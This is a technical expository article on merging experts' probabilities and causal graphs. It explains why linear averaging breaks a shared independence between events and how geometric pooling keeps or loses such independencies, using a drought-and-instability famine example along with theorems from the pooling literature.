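# Combining Experts' Causal Models and the Loss of Shared Independence

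## Probability pools, independence and causal graphs

Opinion pooling merges several people's probabilities into one set that a group, or someone the group advises, can act on. When two experts agree that two events are independent but disagree about how likely each one is, the usual pooling methods produce compromise probabilities under which the events are no longer independent.

Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, describe an aid agency that wants to know the risk of famine in a region. Both of its experts think that famine comes from a combination of drought and political instability, and that these two are independent of each other, at least in the short term. They disagree about how probable each one is. If the agency averages their probabilities, news of a drought will change its estimate of the chance of instability, though neither expert believes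 it should. The main rival to averaging, the geometric pool, preserves independence when the model contains only those two events, but in general it does not once famine is added.

### Joint distributions and independence

A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values of the variables in a model, and these probabilities sum to one. If the variables are drought and instability, each yes or no, there are four combinations (both, drought alone, instability alone, neither). With *m* yes-or-no variables there are 2^*m* combinations. Every other probability for these variables can be calculated from the joint distribution. For example, the probability of drought is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations that include drought.

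Two events are independent when learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Equivalently (leaving aside events of probability zero), the probability of both is the product of the two separate probabilities:

Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B)

Conditional independence is the same thing once a third thing is known. With the vertical bar for "given", A and B are independent given C when

Pr(A and B | C) = Pr(A | C) × Pr(B | C)

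Two events can be independent and stop being so when C becomes known, and they can also be dependent and become independent.

Independence between *experts* is a separate matter from the independence between *events* discussed above, but the two are easy to confuse because the literature on pooling discusses both. Experts are independent, roughly, when their opinions rest on separate evidence. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show how much this can matter for a single yes-or-no question. Suppose two sources report probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8. If each report is right about one of two equally likely cases, and only one of the cases applies, the correct combination is the average, 0.55. If both sources instead started from even odds and then saw evidence that was conditionally independent given the true answer, the correct method is to multiply their odds,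 which gives a probability of 0.63.

None of that settles whether drought and political instability are related. Two climatologists who have read exactly the same papers are about as dependent as experts can be, yet both can believe that knowing about drought doesn't help predict instability.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph, technically called a directed acyclic graph (DAG), consists of variables joined by arrows from direct cause to effect. No chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The parents of a variable are those with an arrow pointing directly into it. Its descendants are the variables you can reach from it by following arrows forward.

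Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, use a small graph that has become a standard example. The season influences whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each influence whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. No arrow runs from season to slipperiness, because the season affects slipperiness only through the other variables.

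The Markov condition links such a graph to probabilities by requiring that each variable be independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Once someone knows that the pavement is wet, also knowing the season and the state of the sprinkler doesn't help them predict whether the pavement is slippery. The condition is an assumption and can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* notes that it follows mathematically if the causes left out of the model are independent of one another, and that one should expect problems when two variables share a cause that the graph omits.

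The Markov condition also makes the joint distribution much easier to write down. For any distribution, one can build up the probability of a full combination one variable at a time, multiplying the probability of the first value by the probability of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on. If the order runs from causes to effects, a variable's parents all come before it and its descendants all come after it. The Markov condition then lets one delete everything behind the bar except the parents, which leaves

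Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

This is the factorisation of the joint distribution into one table per variable. A graph together with these tables is a Bayesian network. In the sprinkler example, with four seasons and four yes-or-no variables, the full joint distribution takes 63 separate numbers to specify, and the five tables take 17. The saving grows quickly with the size of the model and comes entirely from the independencies. If a merged distribution has lost them, its graph needs more arrows and bigger tables.

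The Markov condition guarantees independencies but no dependencies. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the distribution contains no independencies beyond those the Markov condition requires. It fails when influences happen to cancel. If a fertiliser raised crop yields directly and lowered them by exactly as much through damage to the soil, yields would be independent of fertiliser despite the arrows between them. Such exact cancellations are possible but vanishingly rare among the parameter values of linear models, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats faithfulness as a methodological rule rather than a truth about causation. An independence in an expert's numbers may therefore reflect that expert's causal beliefs or be an accident of the numbers.

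### Three small graphs

We can see most of what follows from a graph's shape with three variables A, B and C, where arrows connect B to both A and C but there is no arrow between A and C.

In a **chain**, A → B → C, as in rain → wet pavement → slippery pavement, the factorisation is

Pr(A) × Pr(B | A) × Pr(C | B)

A and C are in general dependent, since rain makes slipperiness more likely. They are independent given B.

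In a **common cause**, A ← B → C, as in rain ← season → sprinkler, it is

Pr(B) × Pr(A | B) × Pr(C | B)

Again A and C are in general dependent (a running sprinkler suggests a dry season and hence less rain) and independent given B.

The **common effect**, A → B ← C, works the other way round. Drought → famine ← instability is an example. (Many authors call B a collider.) The factorisation is

Pr(A) × Pr(C) × Pr(B | A, C)

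Here A and C are initially independent but generally become dependent once B is known. Suppose that drought has probability 0.2 and instability 0.3, and, for simplicity, that either one is enough to cause famine. Learning of a famine raises the probability of drought to about 0.45. If we then learn that the region is also politically unstable, the instability already accounts for the famine, and the probability of drought drops back to 0.2.

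The chain and the common cause imply the same independence. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, point out that by Bayes' law Pr(A) × Pr(B | A) and Pr(B) × Pr(A | B) both equal the probability of A and B together. One can therefore convert the tables for the chain into tables for the common cause, or for the chain with both arrows reversed, without changing the joint distribution. This method can't produce the tables for the common effect, because its graph implies a different independence. Their general theorem is that two graphs imply the same independencies if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same triples in which two unlinked causes share an effect.

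It follows that two experts can hold identical joint distributions and still disagree about what causes what.

### Observation and intervention

That disagreement has practical consequences, because a causal graph also helps predict what happens when someone acts. An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, Pearl (2013) writes Pr(y | do(X = x)) for the probability of y when someone deliberately holds X at x, and Pr(y | X = x) for the probability of y after observing that X equals x.

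Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, but someone who has just switched it on cannot. Switching it on removes the arrow from season to sprinkler in the graph. In the factorisation, it deletes the sprinkler's own table and fixes the sprinkler at "on" in the other tables, which otherwise stay the same. Galles and Pearl start from a structural causal model, which is richer than a Bayesian network. It has an equation for each variable that determines its value from its direct causes and a random disturbance. Intervening on a variable replaces its equation with a constant.

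The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a numerical example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas do not cause migraines. An observer should put the chance of a migraine at about 0.65 after seeing her eat a banana and at about 0.12 after seeing her abstain. But if she *makes* herself eat one or abstain, the chance is 0.26 either way, the same as before.

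Passive observation, however extensive, cannot distinguish the chain A → B → C, its reversal A ← B ← C, and the graph in which B is the common cause of A and C. Yet setting B from outside changes C in the first graph, A in the second, and both in the third. Experts who agree on every probability may therefore give the aid agency quite different advice about where to spend its money, and a merging method that uses only their joint distributions cannot reflect this difference.

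### The two standard pools

A pooling rule is a function that turns several experts' joint distributions into one pooled distribution. The two rules that dominate the literature both give expert *i* a fixed weight wᵢ, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one.

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average. For any event A,

Pr(A) = w₁Pr₁(A) + … + wₙPrₙ(A)

The geometric pool, also called the logarithmic pool, takes a weighted geometric average for each full combination of outcomes ω and then rescales:

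Pr(ω) = c × Pr₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Prₙ(ω)^wₙ

The constant c makes the results sum to one. The probability of a larger event comes afterwards, by adding up the combinations that belong to it. The rule needs every expert to give every combination some positive probability, since a single zero is a veto, and enough vetoes would leave nothing to rescale. (A different approach, the supra-Bayesian one, has a decision maker treat the experts' statements as data and update on them.)

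*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) connects the linear pool to the quadratic score and the geometric pool to the logarithmic score, the two most common ways of scoring forecasts. Forecasts of 0.01 and 0.001 can receive very different logarithmic scores but nearly the same quadratic score.

The usual way to choose between pooling rules is to list properties that a good rule ought to have and see which rules have them. Four of these properties matter most here:

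- **Unanimity**: if all experts hold the same joint distribution, the pooled distribution is that one.
- **Event-wise independence**: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Despite the name, this has nothing to do with whether events are independent of one another.
- **Marginalisation**: it makes no difference whether one pools the full distributions and then ignores some of the variables, or ignores them first and then pools.
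- **External Bayesianity**: pooling and updating can be done in either order. If everyone learns the same new fact, the result is the same whether the experts update before pooling or the group updates afterwards.

A small example shows where the two pools part ways. Two forecasters with equal weights consider tomorrow's weather:

| | Rain | Snow | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
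| Forecaster 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Geometric pool | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

Both forecasters put the chance of a dry day at one half, but the geometric pool returns 0.56. If they had pooled only "wet" against "dry", it would have returned 0.50. The geometric pool therefore violates both marginalisation and event-wise independence, which McConway proved equivalent in 1981. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, say this makes manipulation possible, because whoever sets the agenda can shift the group's view of one event by adding or removing others.

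Suppose both forecasters now learn that it will not snow. Under the linear pool, updating first and then averaging makes the chance of rain 0.31, while averaging first and then updating makes it 0.33. The linear pool is therefore not externally Bayesian, and someone could manipulate the result by choosing when to disclose a fact. The geometric pool yields 0.29 in either order, because new information multiplies each expert's probability for a given combination by the same factor L (up to rescaling). The pool raises these factors to the experts' weights, and since the weights sum to one, the product L^w₁ × … × L^wₙ is again L.

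Linear and geometric pools both satisfy unanimity. With more than two possible combinations, the linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both unanimity and event-wise independence. The geometric pools are not the only rules that satisfy both unanimity and external Bayesianity, because some rules whose weights vary with the experts' opinions do too. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (2013) cite a 1984 proof by Christian Genest that no rule satisfies unanimity, marginalisation and external Bayesianity together unless it is dictatorial, meaning that its result always equals the view of one fixed expert.

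The aid agency's two experts agree that drought and instability are unrelated, but unanimity does not protect this agreement. It applies only when experts agree on the entire joint distribution, and these two agree on one feature of it. Protecting that feature takes a further property, independence preservation, which requires that any independence, conditional or not, that every expert accepts also hold in the pooled distribution. Dictatorial rules satisfy it trivially.

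## Why averaging probabilities destroys shared independence

Pennock and Wellman give a small case in numbers. Two experts agree that two events are independent. Expert 1 gives both events a probability of 0.5, while Expert 2 gives them 0.8 and 0.6. Let the events be drought and instability, so that the example fits the aid agency. Each expert gets the probabilities of the four combinations by multiplying, and the equal-weight linear pool averages each column:

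| | Both | Drought alone | Instability alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert 2 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Linear pool | 0.365 | 0.285 | 0.185 | 0.165 |

(The published paper has 0.41 where this table has 0.285. That must be a slip, since its four numbers add up to 1.125.)

The pooled probability is 0.65 for drought and 0.55 for instability. If the two were independent, the pooled probability of both would be 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575, but it is 0.365. Learning that there is a drought therefore raises the agency's probability of instability from 0.55 to about 0.56, and learning that there is no drought lowers it to about 0.53.

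The linear pool matches the beliefs of someone who thinks that exactly one expert has the right probabilities and that each is equally likely to be that expert. Expert 2 gave drought a higher probability than Expert 1 did, so observing a drought raises the chance that Expert 2 is right from 0.5 to about 0.62. Expert 2 also gave instability a higher probability, so the pooled probability of instability rises too. In a causal graph, the variable "which expert is right" acts as a common cause of drought and instability, but the pooled model omits it.

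### How much dependence averaging creates

Write aᵢ and bᵢ for expert *i*'s probabilities of events A and B, and ā and b̄ for their weighted averages, which are the pooled probabilities. Every expert treats the events as independent, so expert *i* gives "A and B" the probability aᵢbᵢ. The gap between the pooled probability of both events and the product of the pooled probabilities is then

Pr(A and B) − Pr(A) × Pr(B) = Σ wᵢaᵢbᵢ − āb̄ = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄)

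The last expression is the weighted covariance, across experts, of their probabilities for the two events. It is positive when the experts who think A more likely also tend to think B more likely, and negative when they tend to think B less likely. It depends only on the experts' weights and probabilities, not on any connection between drought and instability.

With two experts the covariance simplifies to

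w₁w₂(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)

In the example, this product is 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0075, the difference between 0.365 and 0.3575. It is zero only if the experts agree on the probability of one of the events or one expert has all the weight. Bradley and colleagues derive the equal-weight version of this condition for the aid agency.

The effect is small in Pennock and Wellman's example because the experts nearly agree about instability, but it can be much larger. If one expert gave both events a probability of 0.1 and the other gave both 0.9, news of a drought would raise the pooled probability of instability from 0.5 to 0.82.

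With three or more experts, the covariance can also be zero by coincidence. Suppose three equally weighted experts give drought probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and instability probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. Both averages are 0.4 and the pooled probability of both events is 0.16, the product of the averages, so the events remain independent even though the experts disagree about both. If the third expert raises the probability of instability from 0.3 to 0.4, the events become dependent in the pooled distribution.

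Conditional independence given some further event C obeys the same formula, except that the probabilities are conditional on C and each expert's weight is proportional to wᵢPrᵢ(C), because learning C shifts weight toward the experts who thought it more likely. To keep every independence in a large causal graph, two experts would have to agree on one of the relevant conditional probabilities for each one, which is unlikely. Pennock and Wellman conclude that a Bayesian network for the linear pool would in general need an arrow between every pair of variables, and so would be "not an object of particular value". The sprinkler graph would go from 17 numbers back to 63, even if every expert had drawn the same graph.

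### Why the linear pool is hard to avoid

A pooling rule must be linear if it meets two conditions: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event (event-wise independence), and it is zero whenever theirs are all zero (zero preservation). János Aczél and Carl Wagner showed this in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981. Replacing averaging with a nonlinear rule therefore means giving up at least one of these conditions.

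Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, sets out a proof that needs at least three states, where a state is one full combination of outcomes. It applies event-wise independence only to single states. Let X be the list of the experts' probabilities for state 1, and Y the list for state 2. State 3 takes whatever is left, and any other states get zero. Event-wise independence means that there are functions f₁, f₂ and f₃ which turn these lists into pooled probabilities. The pooled probabilities sum to one, so

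f₁(X) + f₂(Y) + f₃(1 − X − Y) = 1

Now let every expert move all of state 1's probability over to state 2. By zero preservation state 1 drops out, which leaves

f₂(X + Y) + f₃(1 − X − Y) = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives f₂(X + Y) = f₁(X) + f₂(Y). Setting Y to zero shows that f₁ and f₂ are the same function, f, and therefore that

f(X + Y) = f(X) + f(Y)

A function that adds up in this way and never goes negative must be a weighted sum of the experts' probabilities. The weights sum to one because the pooled probabilities do. This result requires at least three states, so that one can stay fixed while probability moves between the other two. With only two states, many non-linear rules also qualify.

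Dropping zero preservation does not help much. Wagner reports a 1984 theorem that he proved with Aczél and C. T. Ng about rules that pool each state separately. If the number of states is finite and at least three, such a rule is either a linear pool or a blend of the experts' distributions with a fixed distribution that ignores them. Some blends use negative weights. One gives each of *m* states the probability (1 − p)/(m − 1), where p is a particular expert's probability for that state, so the group assigns its highest probability to the state that expert considers least likely.

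Rounding restricts the choice of rule further. Mark Shattuck and Wagner proved that if the experts and the group may all report only whole percentages, every rule that pools each state separately either is dictatorial or returns the same distribution whatever the experts think.

Pooling fewer events doesn't help much either. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) extends the characterisation of linear pooling to groups that consider only some events, except when those events, roughly speaking, form a single chain in which each entails the next.

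People use linear pools for serious purposes. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, mention a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that gave equal weight to each expert's estimate of how often reactor accidents happen.

But event-wise independence is a stronger requirement than it looks, because it requires the same function, and hence the same weights, for every state, as the proof above shows. Bradley and colleagues object that the aid agency would want to trust climatologists more about rainfall and political scientists more about conflict, which a linear pool does not allow.

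In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, Dietrich and List (2017) question whether event-wise independence should apply to compound events such as "the economy will grow or atmospheric CO2 causes global warming". People usually judge a compound event by thinking about its parts, so it seems odd to forbid the group from doing the same. They propose requiring event-wise independence only for events the group treats as premises.

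This objection applies to drought and instability because "both" is a compound event. If Expert 2's probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.6, but Expert 1 now gives 0.4 for drought and 0.625 for instability, Expert 1's probability for both is still 0.25. If the group averages the two single probabilities, independence now requires a probability of 0.6 × 0.6125 = 0.3675 for both events, where before it required 0.3575. But under event-wise independence, the group's probability for both depends only on the experts' probabilities for both, which are still 0.25 and 0.48, so it cannot be 0.3575 in one case and 0.3675 in the other.

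### From Laddaga's objection to Genest and Wagner's theorem

Pennock and Wellman trace the basic observation to the statistician Udny Yule, who recognised in 1903 that averaging two distributions can hide an independence they share.

In 1977, Robert Laddaga raised this loss of shared independence as an objection to the philosopher Keith Lehrer's theory of group belief. Lehrer had proposed that a group should average its members' probabilities, with weights based on their repeated assessments of one another's expertise. Laddaga had little objection to the weights, but he rejected any sort of averaging. He argued that "prior theoretical concerns usually determine which events are considered independent", so a method that overrides a shared judgement of independence is badly flawed.

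Lehrer and Wagner (1983) replied with a theorem in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*. Suppose that there are at least three states, that the pooled probability of each state depends only on the experts' probabilities for that state, and that the pooling rule satisfies zero preservation. Then the only rules that preserve all shared independencies are dictatorial. Laddaga had himself endorsed an equivalent of zero preservation when he held that if every member accepts that two propositions exclude each other, the group should too.

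The proof starts from the fact that any such rule is a linear pool. Suppose an expert with positive weight w gives drought a probability of 1/3 and instability 2/3, everyone else gives them 2/3 and 1/3, and all the experts regard the two as independent. By the covariance formula, drought and instability have a covariance of −w(1 − w)/9 in the pool, which is zero only when w is 0 or 1. Since the rule must preserve independence and w is positive, this expert must have all the weight.

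The example needs four states because, with exactly three, two events can be independent only if at least one of them has probability 0 or 1. Lehrer and Wagner use a case of that kind, though they admit that some readers might find it unusual. They credit Norman Dalkey, at the RAND Corporation, with a weaker version from 1972, which assumed that a single function pools all probabilities, including conditional ones. Wagner published further limitative theorems in 1984. Pennock and Wellman cite that paper and one by Christian Genest from the same year for formal proofs that non-dictatorial linear pools cannot preserve independence.

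One could still avoid these results by giving up event-wise independence, as the geometric pool does when it rescales its results. But Genest and Wagner (1987), in *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis*, considered rules under which each state's pooled probability depends, up to rescaling, only on the experts' probabilities for that state. They proved that if there are five or more possible states, no non-dictatorial rule of this kind preserves all shared independencies.

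The class of rules includes the linear pool, the geometric pool and most others in the literature. Under every rule in the class, the ratio between the pooled probabilities of two states does not depend on how the experts divide their remaining probability among the other states.

A simplified version of the argument shows where the number five comes from. Drought and instability are independent exactly when

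Pr(both) × Pr(neither) = Pr(drought alone) × Pr(instability alone)

Now split "neither" into two states, one with a good harvest and one with a poor harvest, which makes five states in all. Let x and y be the lists of the experts' probabilities for these two. A rule in Genest and Wagner's class gives each state a score, g, which depends only on the experts' probabilities for that state, and then rescales the scores to sum to one. Rescaling multiplies both sides of the equation by the same factor, so it is enough to look at the scores:

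g(both) × [g(x) + g(y)] = g(drought alone) × g(instability alone)

Suppose that every expert moves some probability from the good harvest to the poor one and changes nothing else. All of them still regard drought and instability as independent, and the scores of the other three states stay the same. So g(x) + g(y) must stay the same too (provided the score for "both" is not zero), which means it depends only on the total x + y. This is nearly the additive equation from the linear-pool proof, and it has nearly the same solution, in which g is a weighted sum of the experts' probabilities plus a constant. Genest and Wagner then eliminate every rule of this form except dictatorship. When the constant is zero, the rule is a linear pool, and the covariance formula is enough to do this.

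With four states, there is no spare state to split. If all probabilities are positive, the only shared independencies that matter are those in which the four states form a two-by-two table like the one for drought and instability. A rule preserves such an independence if the table's two diagonal products, when equal for every expert, are also equal after pooling. The geometric pool does this because raising probabilities to a power keeps equal products equal.

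There are others. Sundberg and Wagner (1987), in *A functional equation arising in multi-agent statistical decision theory*, solved the equation behind the four-state case and found solutions with two free constants for each expert. One can check that the test is met by any rule that scores a state by multiplying together, for all the experts, terms of the form

x^α × e^(βx(1 − x))

where x is the expert's probability for the state and α and β are that expert's constants. Setting every β to zero, with non-negative α's that sum to one, gives back the geometric pool.

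However, four states is very few, and adding famine to drought and instability already makes eight. Genest and Wagner concluded that independence preservation is a bad requirement. The theorem also leaves open rules whose score for a state depends on the experts' probabilities for other states. In *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, Wagner (2011) finds that there is a natural method of preserving independence if one relaxes the conditions on pooling and fixes in advance a finite list of variables whose independence matters.

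### Protecting only the independencies between basic events

One might also object that Genest and Wagner's requirement is too strong, because it covers every pair of events built from the states, however contrived. Pennock and Wellman give the example of "A₃ without A₇" and "either A₄ without A₂, or A₇". If these two events were independent under every expert's probabilities, hardly anyone would notice or care, and no Bayesian network over the basic events could represent their independence. A modeller might be satisfied if the pool preserved independencies between the basic events A₁, A₂ and so on, which are the variables in the graph.

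Pennock and Wellman show that this weaker requirement doesn't help. The argument about splitting a state used only the independence of drought and instability, which are both basic events, so it still works when a third basic event splits the state. The score must again be a weighted sum plus a constant.

But the last step, from there to dictatorship, now fails. Consider the rule that ignores the experts and gives all 2^*m* combinations the same probability. Under it every basic event has probability one half and is independent of all the others, so the rule cannot destroy an independence between basic events. It is not dictatorial, and its score for a state depends on nothing at all, which trivially satisfies Genest and Wagner's condition. (It does violate their stronger requirement. With eight equally likely states, an event made up of two states and an event made up of three could be independent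 only if they had three quarters of a state in common.)

Unanimity excludes such a rule. A weighted sum plus a constant can satisfy unanimity only if the weights sum to one and the constant is zero. The rule is then a linear pool, and the 0.365 example shows that linear pools do not keep even two basic events independent. This proves Pennock and Wellman's Proposition 1, which states that no rule can simultaneously preserve independencies between basic events, satisfy unanimity, avoid dictatorship and make each state's pooled probability depend, up to rescaling, only on the experts' probabilities for that state.

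Only some shared independencies cause this problem. The proof has to move probability between two states that differ only in the third event, here the harvest, while keeping drought and instability independent. It would fail if all the experts thought the three events were completely independent of one another, because the harvest probabilities could not shift in this way. The impossibility arises even if we consider only cases where two basic events are independent by themselves but, for at least one expert, become dependent once something else is known. Drought and instability are such a case because both can cause famine. If the independence holds for every expert whatever else they learn, the geometric pool can preserve it.

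## What geometric pooling keeps and what it loses

When a model contains only drought and instability, the geometric pool keeps them independent. Write d for "drought" or "no drought" and s for "instability" or "stability". An expert who thinks the two are independent gives each combination the probability Prᵢ(d) × Prᵢ(s). The pool raises these products to the experts' weights and multiplies them, which gives

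Pr(d, s) = c × [Pr₁(d)^w₁ × … × Prₙ(d)^wₙ] × [Pr₁(s)^w₁ × … × Prₙ(s)^wₙ]

The first bracket depends only on drought and the second only on instability, so the two are independent in the pooled distribution.

In Pennock and Wellman's example, one expert gives drought and instability probabilities of 0.5 each, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. With equal weights, the geometric pool gives drought 0.667, instability 0.551 and both together 0.367, which is the product of the first two, so the two events stay independent. In the more extreme case, where one expert gave both events 0.1 and the other gave both 0.9, learning of a drought leaves the geometric pool's probability of instability at 0.5, whereas the linear pool's rose to 0.82.

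### Markov networks

The argument extends to larger models if a Markov network can represent their independencies. A Markov network is an undirected graph in which each variable is independent of all the others once its neighbours are known. For example, the network rain – wet pavement – slippery pavement represents the same independence as the chain with arrows.

Pennock and Wellman's Proposition 3 states that the geometric pool preserves every independence of this kind that all the experts accept. To see why, let A be one variable, W its neighbours and X all the remaining variables. Each expert's joint distribution then splits into two factors:

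Prᵢ(a, w, x) = Prᵢ(a | w) × Prᵢ(w, x)

Powers and products of such expressions split in the same way, so the pool has the form

Pr(a, w, x) = c × F(a, w) × G(w, x)

Here F collects the experts' values of Prᵢ(a | w), each raised to that expert's weight, and G does the same for Prᵢ(w, x). To find the pooled probability of a given w and x, one divides this expression by its sum over all the values of A. Both c and G cancel:

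Pr(a | w, x) = F(a, w) / Σ F(a′, w)

The right-hand side doesn't involve x, so A is still independent of X given W. No step requires the weights to sum to one, so the result holds for any rule that multiplies powers of the experts' probabilities and rescales.

If all the experts accept the same Markov network, the pooled distribution fits it too. Geometric pooling also preserves the only independence in a three-variable chain or common cause (A and C given B), because that independence involves every variable in the model.

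This last condition matters because, if some variable belonged to none of A, W and X, one would have to sum the pooled probabilities over its values, and a sum of products doesn't in general split into factors.

### Disagreement about a common effect

In drought → famine ← instability, the two causes are independent when famine is unknown, so famine is a variable of this leftover kind. Suppose both experts give drought and instability a probability of 0.5 each and regard them as independent. Expert 1 gives famine a probability of 0.9 if both occur and 0.1 otherwise. Expert 2 gives it 0.1 in every case. With equal weights, the geometric pool works out as follows:

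| | Both | Drought alone | Instability alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: famine | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Expert 1: no famine | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Expert 2: famine | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Expert 2: no famine | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Geometric average: famine | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Geometric average: no famine | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
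| Sum of the two averages | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| After rescaling | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 |

After pooling, drought and instability each have a probability of 0.444. If they were independent, both would occur with probability 0.198, but the pooled probability is 0.167. Learning of a drought lowers the probability of instability from 0.444 to 0.375. The experts agreed completely about drought and instability and disagreed only about what follows when both occur. Their disagreement about this effect made its causes dependent in the pooled distribution.

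The linear pool handles this case because it satisfies marginalisation. Adding famine to the model leaves the causes independent, with a probability of 0.5 each. The linear pool makes the causes dependent when experts disagree about the causes, whereas the geometric pool does so when they disagree about the effect.

More generally, adding famine multiplies the score of each combination of d and s (its pooled probability before rescaling) by

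S(d, s) = Σ Pr₁(f | d, s)^w₁ × … × Prₙ(f | d, s)^wₙ

where the sum runs over "famine" and "no famine". S equals 1 when the experts agree about the chance of famine in that situation and is smaller when they disagree. In the example it is 0.6 for "both" and 1 elsewhere. The pool thus moves probability away from situations whose consequences the experts dispute. It is hard to see why it should, since a dispute over how bad a double crisis would be is no evidence that the crisis won't happen. The causes stay independent only if S itself splits into a factor for drought and a factor for instability, as it does when the disagreement is equally large in all four situations.

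### Building a consensus network

Experts who draw causal graphs usually include common effects, so their graphs will not survive geometric pooling intact. Pennock and Wellman give a procedure for finding a graph that does fit the pool:

1. In each expert's graph, link every pair of variables that share an effect, then drop the direction of all arrows. This yields a Markov network for each expert.
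2. Take the union of these networks, keeping any link that at least one expert has.
3. Triangulate the union. That is, add links until every ring of four or more variables has a shortcut across it.
4. Turn the links back into arrows, following the order in which the third step processed the variables.

Taking the union of the links in the experts' networks is safe because an expert's distribution that satisfies a network without a given link also satisfies that network with the link added. Triangulation is also needed, since no Bayesian network can represent exactly the independencies of four variables linked in a ring.

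The sprinkler graph shows how many extra numbers this requires. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement, so the first step links them, and the resulting graph is already triangulated. If all the experts agree on the graph, the consensus network needs 21 numbers, compared with 17 for each expert's network and 63 for a full joint distribution. If one expert adds an arrow from season to slipperiness, because of winter ice, then season and wet pavement also share an effect. The first step links them too, and the total rises to 39.

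Triangulation can make a large network grow exponentially even when every expert has drawn the same graph, and taking the union of differing graphs makes the growth worse. A triangulated network can still be exponentially smaller than the full joint distribution. Pennock and Wellman point out that the most popular algorithms for exact calculation in Bayesian networks triangulate them anyway.

They give an algorithm that fills in the tables in time proportional to nm²2^q, for *n* experts, *m* events and at most *q* parents per variable. For the linear pool, they prove that computing a single table entry is NP-hard even if all the experts share one graph, so probably no method is fast in every case.

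The consensus network also loses its causal meaning. The arrow between rain and the sprinkler comes from the order of processing, and no expert believes in it. Anyone who read it causally would conclude that switching on the sprinkler affects the weather, or that rain switches the sprinkler on or off.

### Updating before or after pooling

The main argument for the geometric pool is that pooling and updating give the same result in either order. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak 2014) shows how a group can lose money when the order matters. A company's board is evenly split over two possible investments, an anvil factory and a balloon factory. Half the members give anvils a 2/3 chance of success and balloons 1/3, the other half reverse these numbers, and everyone regards the two outcomes as independent. The board bets according to the average of its members' probabilities.

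A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member puts the chance of that at 5/9, so the bet looks worth about $20,600 and the board accepts. A year later, once the anvil factory's fate is known, the broker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory meets the same fate. The members' probabilities for this are 1/3 and 2/3, which average to 1/2, so the bet looks worth $18,500 and the board accepts again. The board has now paid $38,000 for two bets, exactly one of which will pay $37,000.

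The broker exploits the dependence that averaging creates. The board's original average gave each factory a 1/2 chance of success but made it more likely than not that one would succeed and the other fail. If the board had updated that average on the news about anvils, it would have put the chance of both factories having the same outcome at 4/9 and refused the second bet.

Under the geometric pool, each of the four combinations gets a probability of 1/4, so the first bet is worth only $18,500 and the board turns it down, even though every member wanted to take it. The refusal also depends on how finely the board divides the possibilities. If it had pooled only "exactly one succeeds" and "not exactly one", the geometric pool would have given "exactly one succeeds" a probability of 5/9, and the board would have accepted the bet.

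Overruling unanimous members is hard to avoid, though it sounds like a serious fault. Russell and colleagues prove that no pooling rule for a group of two can commute with updating, treat the members interchangeably and preserve every probability on which they agree. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) hold in *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field, that no single pooling strategy works for every occasion.

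Russell and colleagues also prove that weighted geometric rules are the only ones that commute with updating, change continuously with the experts' probabilities and treat all states alike. Suppose the group learns that one of two particular states is the true one. If the experts update before pooling, each keeps only the ratio between their probabilities for those two states, so the pooled ratio can depend only on the experts' ratios. Because the rule treats all states alike, the same function F gives the pooled ratio for every pair. The ratio of state 1 to state 3 is the ratio of 1 to 2 times the ratio of 2 to 3, so F of a product must equal the product of the F values. The only continuous functions that satisfy this are products of powers of the experts' ratios.

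Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* earlier derived the geometric pool from a stronger requirement, that pooling commute with Bayes' rule for any likelihood the experts share.

### Zeros and shared evidence

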